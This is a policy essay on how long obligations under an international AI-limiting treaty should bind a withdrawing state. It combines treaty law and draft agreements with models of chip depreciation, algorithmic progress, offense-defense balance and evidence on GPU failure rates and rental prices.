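# How long should AI treaty obligations last after a state withdraws? Matching survival periods to chip depreciation and algorithmic progress

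## Survival periods, and what a state holds when it leaves

A survival clause keeps some treaty obligations binding on a state for a set time after it leaves the treaty. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, has one in Article 47(3). The clause protects certain investments made before a state's exit for another 20 years, and investors can still take the state to arbitration during that time, according to the think tank IISD (2024). Bilateral investment treaties, in which two states protect each other's investors, usually set the period at ten years, according to *Terminating a Bilateral Investment Treaty* (2020).

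An international agreement to limit AI development would raise the same issue in a different form. Suppose several states agree to hold back the most powerful AI systems, and one of them leaves six years later. It still has data centres full of chips, copies of the AI models it has already built, and engineers who know how to build more. An investment treaty's clause protects people who spent money because they relied on the treaty, whereas a clause in an AI agreement would restrain the departing state for as long as what it kept could do damage. The survival period is the time after withdrawal takes effect during which some treaty obligations still bind that state, and it is hard to say how long it should be.

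### What withdrawal does in law

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the default rules for leaving or ending a treaty. Withdrawal ends one state's membership, and a treaty with many members normally continues without that state. Termination ends the treaty for everyone. In *Terminating Treaties*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer stresses that states can write whatever exit conditions they like, and that a state accepts those conditions when it joins.

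Under Article 70 of the Convention, withdrawal releases the state from any obligation "further to perform" the treaty from the date the withdrawal takes effect. It does not undo rights, obligations or legal situations that the parties already created by carrying out the treaty. So if a state had handed over a batch of chips under an AI agreement before withdrawing, the handover would presumably stand, but the duty to hand over the next batch would lapse.

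These default rules apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree", which allows a treaty to include a survival clause. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the Convention's text, took the view that such terms prevail over them. Its commentary cites a 1962 convention on the liability of operators of nuclear ships, under which liability for a nuclear incident continues "for a certain period" after the convention ends, for ships licensed while it was in force. That is close to what an AI agreement would need, since the obligation stays attached to a dangerous object that came into use under the treaty.

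Without such a clause, very few obligations would remain after a state withdraws. Article 43 of the Convention preserves any duty that a state would have under international law even without the treaty. That matters for the laws of war, many of which bind states independently of any treaty. It would matter far less for a numerical limit on AI training, which would exist only because of the treaty.

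The survival period is easy to confuse with the notice period and the treaty's duration. The notice period runs from the day a state announces its withdrawal to the day it leaves, and the whole treaty binds the state throughout. According to the Commission, one purpose of notice is to let the other parties prepare. Under Article 68, the state may also revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect. The treaty's duration is how long the treaty lasts for the states that stay in it, and a treaty of unlimited duration can have a survival period of any length or none.

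For example, under a treaty with 12 months' notice and a five-year survival period, a state that gives notice on 1 January 2030 leaves on 1 January 2031. The obligations named in the survival clause bind it until 1 January 2036, six years after it gave notice. Its other obligations under the treaty end when it leaves.

If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that a state cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. In those cases, the state must give at least 12 months' notice. Helfer recounts that the drafters disagreed about which treaties implied such a right. Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the Commission on the subject, put disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. An AI agreement resembles a disarmament treaty in some ways and a technology agreement in others, so its drafters would be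 wise to state explicitly whether a state can leave.

A withdrawing state might also argue that technology had changed too much for a long survival period to make sense. Article 62 allows a plea of fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Everyone who negotiates an AI agreement will foresee fast technical change, so the plea looks weak. The other parties could agree to waive the remaining years, but the withdrawing state could not count on that. The drafters therefore have to get the survival period roughly right when they write the clause, possibly many years before any state leaves.

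### Chips, weights and know-how

A modern AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. To train a model, a program feeds it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well. Developers then usually do post-training, a further round that starts from the finished weights and improves particular abilities. Running a model, called inference, means using the weights without changing them to answer a question or carry out a task. Each use takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, though millions of uses add up.

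FLOP measures the amount of computation in a training run. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Because chips differ greatly in speed, treaty drafters convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format common in AI work. The unit measures only arithmetic speed, not memory.

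The number of chips a state holds at exit gives a fairly direct estimate of how soon it could finish a training run of a given size. A single H100 working at full speed would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Sixteen would take two years, and a thousand would take under 12 days. Real training runs do not reach full speed, and at half speed all these times double.

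**Chips** are the most tangible of the three assets a state holds when it leaves. They are expensive, specialised and countable, and can train new models or run existing ones. They wear out and newer chips outperform them, but withdrawal does not make them slower.

**Trained weights** are a file that a state can copy at almost no cost, and they do not wear out with use. Running them still requires chips. A state can also build on an old model, since improving it through post-training can take much less computation than training a new one.

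**Know-how** is the capability a developer carries from one model version to the next: how to design the model, prepare the data, keep thousands of chips working together and choose among training methods. Some of it is in papers and code, and the rest is in people's heads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to frontier research. The lowest estimate is from David Luan, then head of Amazon's research lab for general AI, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. His remark, quoted in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, is one executive's impression of how many people could lead such a project, a smaller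 group than those who could usefully work on it.

The three assets (chips, model weights and know-how) depend on each other. Without chips, a state cannot run its weights, and its researchers can publish papers but not train models. As those researchers keep learning, the same chips produce better models than they did at exit. A single survival period would have to cover all three assets, and there is no reason to expect them to lose value at the same speed.

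### What published drafts say about leaving

The most detailed proposal is by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Its aim is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join. The annotated draft, a companion version, has a nearly identical exit article.

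Its main limits are on computation:

- Any training run above 10^24 FLOP is prohibited, and so is post-training above 10^23 FLOP.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents must sit in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Other articles in the draft require monitoring of chip production and restrict research that would make training more efficient.

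Some existing models were trained with more computation than the training limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with openly available weights, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. The draft allows continued use of existing models. A state that left such an agreement after several years could therefore still hold weights from models trained before the agreement began, with more computation than it had since allowed any member to use.

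The agreement has unlimited duration, but Article XV lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula familiar from arms control. The party must give 12 months' notice, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention, which uses the same formula, requires only 90 days. During the 12 months, the withdrawing state must cooperate in certifying that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move every covered chip cluster, along with assets such as advanced chipmaking equipment, out of its territory into approved hands, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal provisions.

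If the removal worked, most of the chips would be gone before any survival period could start. Some would remain, since the duty covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and a state may hold smaller sets. The article less clearly covers weights and know-how, and engineers' knowledge can't be removed. Its examples are all hardware, so anything else has to come under the general wording about being unable to build or deploy dangerous systems.

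The draft has one provision that applies after a state leaves. A state that has withdrawn "remains subject to Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Protective Actions, defined in Article XII, include sabotage by cyber operations, seizure of chip clusters and, as a last resort, military strikes. The provision has no time limit. It preserves what the remaining members may do to the former member but lists no duties that the former member still owes, so it is not a survival clause in the ordinary sense. Article XII applies in the same way to states that never joined.

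An earlier draft treaty for a global cap on training computation is simpler. It also starts with a ban above 10^24 FLOP, but it counts operations in a 32-bit format, so the two limits are not quite the same. It regulates systems above 10^21 FLOP and requires the parties to review the ban's threshold at least once a year, explicitly because better algorithms will make dangerous systems cheaper to build. Its withdrawal clause uses the same "supreme interests" formula, calls for a statement of reasons, and sets a notice period of six months. No clause covers the chips, models or knowledge that a state keeps when it leaves. Under the default in Article 70, every obligation would end on the day of exit, and a state with a large data centre could then lawfully start a training run that the treaty had prohibited.

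Neither draft sets a fixed survival period. The MIRI draft relies on removing the hardware before a state withdraws and on an open-ended threat afterwards, while the compute-cap draft relies on six months of notice. Investment treaties do set fixed periods, such as the Energy Charter Treaty's twenty years, but those periods exist to protect investors and are unrelated to how quickly a chip or a model goes out of date. Two or five years would suit the pace of the AI industry better, but all three figures still need to be compared with the rate at which chips, weights and know-how lose their value.

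## Three meanings of strategic value

Before choosing a survival period of two, five or twenty years, the drafters have to decide what they mean by strategic value. It could mean the withdrawing state's share of the world's computing capacity, the number of months it trails the frontier (the most capable models or the largest training runs at a given date), or its ability to do a particular dangerous thing, such as train a model that helps design a pathogen, regardless of what others can do by then. The first two measure relative value, which is what an asset is worth compared with what others hold at the same date, and the third measures absolute value. A stock of chips can lose relative value for years while its absolute value rises.

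### A state that leaves with a million chips

Suppose a state leaves the agreement with one million H100-equivalents, one frontier model and the research staff who built it, and then neither buys nor makes more chips. (The example assumes that the agreement lacks the MIRI draft's duty to give up chips before leaving, or that the state evaded that duty.) At half their peak speed, a million H100s could in principle reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 34 minutes. In 90 days, they could complete a training run about 3,800 times that limit.

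Three rates determine how the state's position changes from there:

- d is the rate at which the state loses chips, because they fail or because it switches them off.
- g is the rate at which the world's total stock of computing capacity grows, after subtracting the chips that wear out.
- a is the rate of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

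All three are in log points a year, a unit for continuous growth and decay. A fall of one log point leaves about 37 percent of a quantity, and a fall of 0.69 leaves half, so a stock that decays at rate d has a half-life of 0.69/d years. Log points are convenient because rates can be added and subtracted.

### Share of the world's computing capacity

After T years the state still has a fraction exp(−dT) of its chips, while the world's stock has grown by a factor of exp(gT). Dividing one by the other gives the state's share, where s0 is its share on the day of exit:

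share after T years = s0 · exp(−(d + g)T)

If the drafters can name a share s* that they would consider harmless, the period needed to reach it is:

T = ln(s0/s*) / (d + g)

Suppose the million chips make up 5 percent of the world's stock at exit, and the drafters regard 0.5 percent as harmless. The share has to fall tenfold, so the survival period would be ln 10/(d + g), or about 2.3/(d + g), years. If the state left with twice as many chips, the period would be only 0.69/(d + g) years longer. Errors in the rates have a larger effect. If d + g turns out to be half of what the drafters assumed, the period should have been twice as long. The formula cannot determine s*, which is a judgement about how much computing capacity one state can safely hold outside the agreement.

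Algorithmic progress does not appear in either formula. Better algorithms let the same chips produce a better model, as if there were more chips, and researchers call the total adjusted for this effect "effective compute". If everyone has the same algorithms, the state's effective compute and the rest of the world's both grow by a factor of exp(aT), which cancels out of the state's share. If the state's own algorithms improve at a different rate b, its share of effective compute falls at d + g + a − b. A state cut off from new research would lose its share faster than the simple formula implies, and a state whose staff made secret advances could lose it more slowly.

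### Months behind the frontier

If nobody improves a trained model's weights, its lag grows by 12 months every year, whatever the values of d, g and a.

Chips are more complicated, because the state can keep training new models on them. Suppose the largest training runs always use the same fraction of the world's stock. Effective compute at the frontier then grows at a + g, while the state's own changes at a − d. If the state was level with the frontier when it left, its lag in years is:

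lag after T years = T · (d + g) / (a + g)

Here a does not cancel. The more of the world's progress comes from algorithms that the state can also use, the more slowly the state falls behind, and when a exceeds d it loses less than 12 months a year. A lag is easy to picture but does not show the size of the gap in effective compute. A state that is one year behind is a + g log points behind, so the same lag is a wider gap when the field is moving faster.

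### The ability to do a given dangerous thing

Absolute value ignores the rest of the world, so g drops out. If E0 is the state's effective compute at exit, then:

effective compute after T years = E0 · exp((a − d)T)

Effective compute falls only if d exceeds a, meaning the state loses chips faster than algorithms improve. If a is larger, a shrinking stock of chips can train better models each year. A state could even withdraw without a dangerous capability and acquire it later without adding any chips. If the capability requires effective compute of E* and the state leaves with E0, it reaches E* after ln(E*/E0)/(a − d) years. If the survival period ended just before then, the state would be free of its obligations when it gained the capability.

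The three measures can diverge. Suppose that a and g are both twice d. By the time the state has lost half its chips, its share of world capacity has fallen to an eighth of its original level, and its lag has grown by three-quarters of the time since it withdrew. But its remaining chips can do twice as much as the original million could when it withdrew. Someone looking at the share might end the obligations at that point, while someone looking at absolute ability would want to tighten them.

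The formula for absolute value is too simple because it applies a single rate, a, to every stock of chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than it has helped small ones. If so, a does not fully cancel from the share, because the rest of the world, with its growing stock of chips, gains more from each new method than the withdrawing state does with its shrinking stock.

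*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. A developer whose computing power stopped growing would eventually stop improving. In that case, the absolute ability of the state in our example would rise for a while, level off, and then decline as its chips failed. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they kept scaling up. A state with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for methods that suit that stock.

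On the other hand, a rate estimated from progress at the frontier could be too low for absolute value, which depends on the cost of existing capabilities. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on effective compute but acknowledges that algorithms may cut this cost faster than they extend the frontier.

### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

The state can become more dangerous and fall further behind at the same time because cheaper training has two effects, described in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance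 each year, so the leaders improve too.

They illustrate this with a large investor, a middling company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to train a model with a new "Capability X". After further improvement the company can train one, and eventually so can the individual, but by then the large investor has moved on to a better model. The access effect thus raises absolute value, while the performance effect preserves the leader's relative advantage.

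In their notation, an investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, and performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware progress improves f_h and algorithmic progress improves f_a. The withdrawing state in the example buys no chips, so it benefits only from improvements in f_a, while improvements in f_h help everyone else expand.

Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, but they doubt that this holds in practice. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of that for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues argue that advances now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and people changing jobs. A withdrawing state whose researchers could no longer move freely between laboratories would lose one of these channels.

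They also describe two situations in which a lead matters less or more than its size suggests. When performance has a ceiling, latecomers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, and a better one would hardly be more useful. If the state's old model already does a dangerous task about as well as anyone can, further progress at the frontier will not make it obsolete for that task. In a direct contest, the side with a slight edge can take nearly all the winnings. In automated trading, for example, a marginally faster trader profits from tiny price differences. In such a contest, an ageing stock of chips could lose most of its strategic value while it still made up a sizeable share of world capacity.

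### The case for counting only relative value

Some people think absolute ability matters little as long as others stay far enough ahead. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, reports hearing the argument in this form: defenders with a GPT-6-level system could stop attacks by a GPT-5-level one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a version of it in 2024 when defending the open release of models. As TIME reported, he wrote that institutions with more computing power could "check bad actors with less compute". Applied to a withdrawing state, the argument runs as follows:

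1. The rest of the world keeps improving, so the gap between it and the state widens.
2. Those who are ahead use their systems for defence, widely enough and soon enough.
3. A sufficiently strong defence defeats anything the older systems can attempt.
4. So once the gap is wide enough, the state's assets can do no serious harm, even if they work as well as ever.

If all of this is right, the share formula is the one to use, and the survival period can end when the share reaches s*.

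The opening premise holds whenever d + g is positive, though an agreement that restrained everyone's AI development would make the gap widen more slowly. The premise about using systems for defence is shakier. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that results about the balance between attack and defence assume that organisations spend money on defence, and an attacker who makes some effort will beat a defender who makes none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools when they have no standard way to establish the tools' reliability, a constraint that attackers don't face. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist quoted by TIME, objected that not all large actors are benevolent, and the dangerous actor in the running example is a large one.

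*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that stronger defences win. It models a contest over software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write working code to exploit it. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and wait for users to install it, which takes about nine weeks on average. The defender benefited from having a better AI model than the attacker. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender was hardly better off. When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had the previous model, the frequency fell to 0.26.

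That only partly supports the relative view. A lead of one model generation cut attacks by about a quarter, which leaves the weaker side far from harmless. The inputs are also uncertain, because a panel of AI-simulated experts estimated each model's abilities from test results.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a simpler model that shows when a lead would be enough. A piece of software has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, at random, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is:

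A · (N − D) / N

If a piece of software has 10 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 5, the attacker can expect to have 2.5 usable ones. If the defender finds all 10, the attacker has none. If the software has 100 flaws instead, and the attacker still finds 5 and the defender 10, the attacker can expect to keep 4.5. The same two-to-one lead gives the defender complete safety in one case and almost none in the other, because safety depends on covering nearly everything the attacker could hit.

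In this model, when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first, and defenders benefit once they begin to cover the whole surface. Strong AI might bring defenders to that point in software. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with the previous model. But the simple version of the formula leaves out the new flaws that programmers constantly add. Garfinkel and Dafoe also doubt that missile defence meets the conditions for defenders to gain this advantage.

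### Attacks that succeed whatever the defender holds

The deeper objection is that some attacks may work against any defence, however advanced. Pilz and colleagues give the example that a very capable protein-prediction model might still fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Scher and colleagues suggest that biological weapons may be cheap to use and infeasible to defend against. They add that even where defence eventually wins, AI systems may for a time be able to attack infrastructure that nobody has yet secured.

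They apply this reasoning to chips when they explain why old chips are worth tracking even if new ones will soon outnumber them, a question close to the one a survival clause raises. They write that risk "derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion". A million chips that can train a dangerous model can still do so after the rest of the world has acquired a hundred million more.

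If the fear is that someone will build an AI that nobody can control, a lead helps even less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in a shorter version of their paper, note that leaders might find such systems too hard to control to use them for defence. Leaders who recognised the danger and held back would also see others catch up, as rising efficiency let more of them build the same systems.

Toner's distinction between frontier and fixed-capability targets helps to sort these cases. A policy can target the largest and most expensive systems of the day, or it can target a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, which gets cheaper every year after it first appears. Regulators face the same choice when they decide which models to regulate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028 would come within a factor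 of ten of the largest one, so a threshold tied to the frontier would catch a steady number. The paper notes that whether to prefer such a threshold to a fixed one depends partly on whether risk comes from absolute computation or from computation relative to the frontier.

For a survival clause, the relative measures suit fears about military or commercial advantage, and perhaps about hacking where defenders are active and well funded. The absolute measure suits fears about pathogens and uncontrollable AI. An agreement to prevent superintelligence, like MIRI's, falls mostly under the absolute measure. With this measure, if algorithmic progress (a) outpaces chip depreciation (d), the state's ability keeps growing and the formula never gives an end date.

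One possible reason to still end the obligations is that other countries have had time to prepare. Toner calls the time between when a dangerous ability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available the "adaptation buffer". She would use it for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these don't depend on having better AI than the attacker. How long they take has little to do with d, g or a, so a survival period based on these measures would have to come from public health and security planning. Toner does not extend the argument to AI takeover, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

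The other reason is that the state could get the same ability elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies how long restricting a model delays an adversary that might obtain an equivalent through theft, a foreign release or its own research. If equivalents become available to the adversary at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still lacks one after T years is exp(−λT). The same arithmetic would apply to a withdrawing state that must not use its old frontier model. Once the state can download an equally capable model, the ban on the old weights achieves very little, although the world has become more dangerous.

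## How long AI chips stay useful

Nvidia's V100 chip cost about $10,000 when it came out in 2018. According to Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), a second-hand one cost about $60 by March 2026, a drop of more than 99 percent. The chip was still useful, and the team built a cluster of 128 used V100s and ran modern language models on it for a year.

Estimates of how long AI chips last range from one to nine years, often because people are measuring different things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase cost. Its market life lasts as long as someone will pay more to use it than it costs to run. Its frontier lifespan is the time from its release to the last known frontier model trained on it. The formulas in the previous section use d, the rate at which a withdrawing state loses chips, and only physical life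 measures that rate directly.

### How often chips break

The most useful recent figures come from Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) followed 448 of Delta's A100 chips for 895 days and 608 of its H100 chips for 146 days. Staff replaced four A100s that would no longer start up and two H100s with memory faults, or about 0.4 percent of the A100s and 0.8 percent of the H100s a year. Because there were only two H100 replacements, the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent a year.

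Liquid cooling keeps Delta's chips at around 40°C on average, and they are busy only about half the time. Staff also removed defective parts during a testing phase before the count began. A state that trained models around the clock in a hotter building would probably lose more chips.

Errors were far more common than replacements. The A100s logged 3,857 errors in a small control processor, and nearly all left the GPU unusable until staff reset it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same system, reports that staff let other jobs on the machine finish, restart it, and return it to service if it passes a health check. They mark the machine as failed and replace the GPU only if the reset fails.

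This distinction explains the much higher failure rate, 9 percent a year, that is often cited in debates about chip lifetimes. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, derived it from 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s. Faults in GPUs and the links between them interrupted the run 148 times, and faults in GPU memory another 72 times. Those 220 interruptions amount to 1.3 per 100 chips over 54 days, or about 9 per 100 chips a year.

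But interruption counts include chips that recover after a reset as well as chips that never work again, because the chips in a large training run work in step and a fault in one can stop the whole job. On Delta, staff replaced one A100 in response to nearly a thousand control-processor errors. A chip that died during Meta's run would also have interrupted it, so 9 percent is better understood as an upper limit on the rate of permanent failure for fairly new H100s under heavy use. Shilov expects failures to become more frequent after the first year, and the limit would not cover that increase.

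The best evidence on ageing comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for nearly seven years. It had few failures for the first two and a half years. The rate then climbed to an average of 12 machines a day, each with one GPU, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues. A year at that rate would have disabled 23 percent of the machines.

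Engineers traced the failures to a manufacturing defect on the card that holds the chip, not in the chip itself, and found that heat and age made it worse. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced about 9,500 cards. It could not replace every card, because Nvidia had stopped making the part and had to find or manufacture replacements. A withdrawing state that had lost access to its supplier could not count on such help. A hidden defect could disable a large part of its stock within a few years, and neither the state nor the treaty's drafters could know this in advance.

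*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of Titan's records and found that reliability depended heavily on cooling. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical paper that reuses the data, counts 19,319 GPUs. Of these, 4,220 failed at least once, either by losing contact with the rest of the machine or through a memory error that the hardware could not correct. Dividing these first failures by the GPU-years gives a rate of roughly 4 percent a year, averaged over good and bad years. The figure is rough because some GPUs may have worked again after a first failure, while the laboratory removed others before they could fail.

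Survival varied widely around the average, depending on a GPU's position in the machine. Cold air entered at the bottom of Titan's cabinets, and Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, read the survival curves as showing that more than 95 percent of GPUs on the bottom level lasted three years. After six years, more than 90 percent of GPUs in the coolest positions and more than 60 percent in the warmest were still working, equivalent to losing under 2 percent and under 9 percent a year, respectively.

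The claim that GPUs under heavy use last "three years at most" is a poor basis for a treaty clause. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous investor's post quoting an unnamed Google architect, and thinks the quote came from a paid interview, in which the architect had a reason to sound sure. Shilov, who reported the claim, could not verify who had made it. Analysts quoted by Ma (2025) in *What happens to old AI chips?* say that Google has seven- to eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, that are fully in use.

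For each figure, the table shows the share of chips that would still work five years after a state withdraws, if the yearly rate stayed constant.

| Evidence | Loss per year | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 replacements | 0.4% | 98% |
| Delta, H100 replacements | 0.8% | 96% |
| Titan, coolest positions | under 2% | over 90% |
| Titan, all first failures | about 4% | about 81% |
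| Titan, warmest positions on the bottom level | under 9% | over 64% |
| Llama 3 run, if every interruption had killed a chip | 9% | 64% |

A reasonable working value for d is 0.04, with a range of 0.01 to 0.09. The central value gives more weight to Titan because its record is longer and includes a serious defect. At 0.04, a stock of chips has a half-life of about 17 years. In the running example, the state that left with a million chips would have about 820,000 after five years. It would have 950,000 if d were 0.01 and 640,000 if d were 0.09.

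These values are much less certain over longer periods. Nobody has run a large stock of modern AI chips for ten years, and the Titan record shows that failure rates can jump with age. But a state that expected no new supplies could take more care of its chips than a company would. It could run them cooler and at lower loads, take parts from broken machines, and keep some chips in storage, where they would probably hardly wear. A state that stored chips could wait out a survival clause with much of its stock in good condition.

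A large training run also needs spare chips to replace ones that fail. Delta's machines were available about 99.3 to 99.4 percent of the time, and Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job would need about 5 percent extra capacity to keep running smoothly. Cao and colleagues set aside 10 percent for their used V100s, after testing the cards and rejecting the unsuitable ones. Either margin would slightly reduce what the state could train at any one time, but the reduction would not grow each year.

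### What company accounts assume

The largest cloud companies expect to earn money from their servers for about as long as Titan ran. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all spread the cost of servers over six years, and predicts that Nvidia's fast release cycle will push this down to five. It argues that GPUs stay useful for longer than two to three years because chips first used for training can later move to inference and other work.

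Critics think the companies overstate their profits by writing off chips too slowly. Kshirsagar (2025), in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, argues that the chips have a useful life of one to three years, while companies including Meta write them off over five to six. His example is Microsoft, which was spending around $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If half of that went on computing hardware that lasted three years, the cost would be about $13 billion a year, but Microsoft would report only about half that on a six-year schedule. Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

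Part of Kshirsagar's case relies on the same unnamed Google architect. His stronger argument is that newer chips are much better. He notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100, which may make a three-year-old chip a poor investment even if it works perfectly. But this argument is about profit, and even if the critics are entirely right about the accounts, a chip written down to zero can still train a model.

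The accounts matter for a survival clause mainly because they suggest when companies will sell their chips. Cao and colleagues say that data centres typically retire GPUs after about three years, and that Nvidia shipped more than three million data-centre GPUs in 2023. A real withdrawing state, unlike the one in the running example, might try to buy some of the retired GPUs, and its losses would then no longer follow d.

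### What renters and buyers pay

If old chips lose their usefulness quickly, their rents should fall as better chips arrive, and for a while they did. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. By October 2025 the price had fallen to about $1.70, and many people in the industry expected it to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips came into use.

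Instead, the H100 rental price rose to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to demand for inference, especially from AI agents working on long tasks, and to a jump in memory prices that made new servers more expensive and slowed their installation. AI companies also renewed their old contracts, so few H100s came back onto the market. Some customers renewed at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. In April 2026, one-year contracts ranged from $2.10 to $2.70, with a midpoint about a fifth below that of early 2023.

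Rents have stayed high since then. In mid-October 2026 the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These measures differ from the SemiAnalysis series for one-year contracts, so the increase since April may be smaller than it looks. In late November the price was still rising from week to week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

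Even older chips have found customers. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip came out. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave had earlier rebooked a batch of H100s at 95 percent of their original price. CoreWeave has an interest in telling investors that its old chips are still valuable, but a signed contract is better evidence than a forecast. The contract does not show that individual chips last nine years, because Nvidia made the A100 until 2024, according to Goedecke, so some of the chips under contract could be only five years old in 2029.

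Resale prices tell a bleaker story. Cao and colleagues collected eBay prices for the V100 and the A100 and fitted a curve to each:

P(t) = P0 · exp(−(t/τ)^β)

Here P0 is the launch price, t is the number of months since the chip's release, τ sets how long the decline takes, and β sets its shape. If β were 1, the price would have a constant half-life. When β is above 1, the price falls slowly at first and then faster and faster.

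| Chip | Launch price | Price in March 2026 | τ (months) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 16GB (2018) | $10,000 | $60 | 48.3 | 2.43 |
| A100 40GB (2020) | $12,000 | $1,900 | 61.7 | 4.66 |

On these curves, the V100 lost half its price in about three and a half years and half of the rest in just over a year more. The A100 took almost five years to lose half its price, then nine months to lose half of the rest.

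The curves fit almost perfectly, but each has only a handful of data points, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The market data also begin three to four years after release, when data centres start selling in bulk. Before that, the curve only connects the launch price to the first resale prices. Two chips are too few to show how the H100 will depreciate, and the 2026 shortage may already have changed the pattern.

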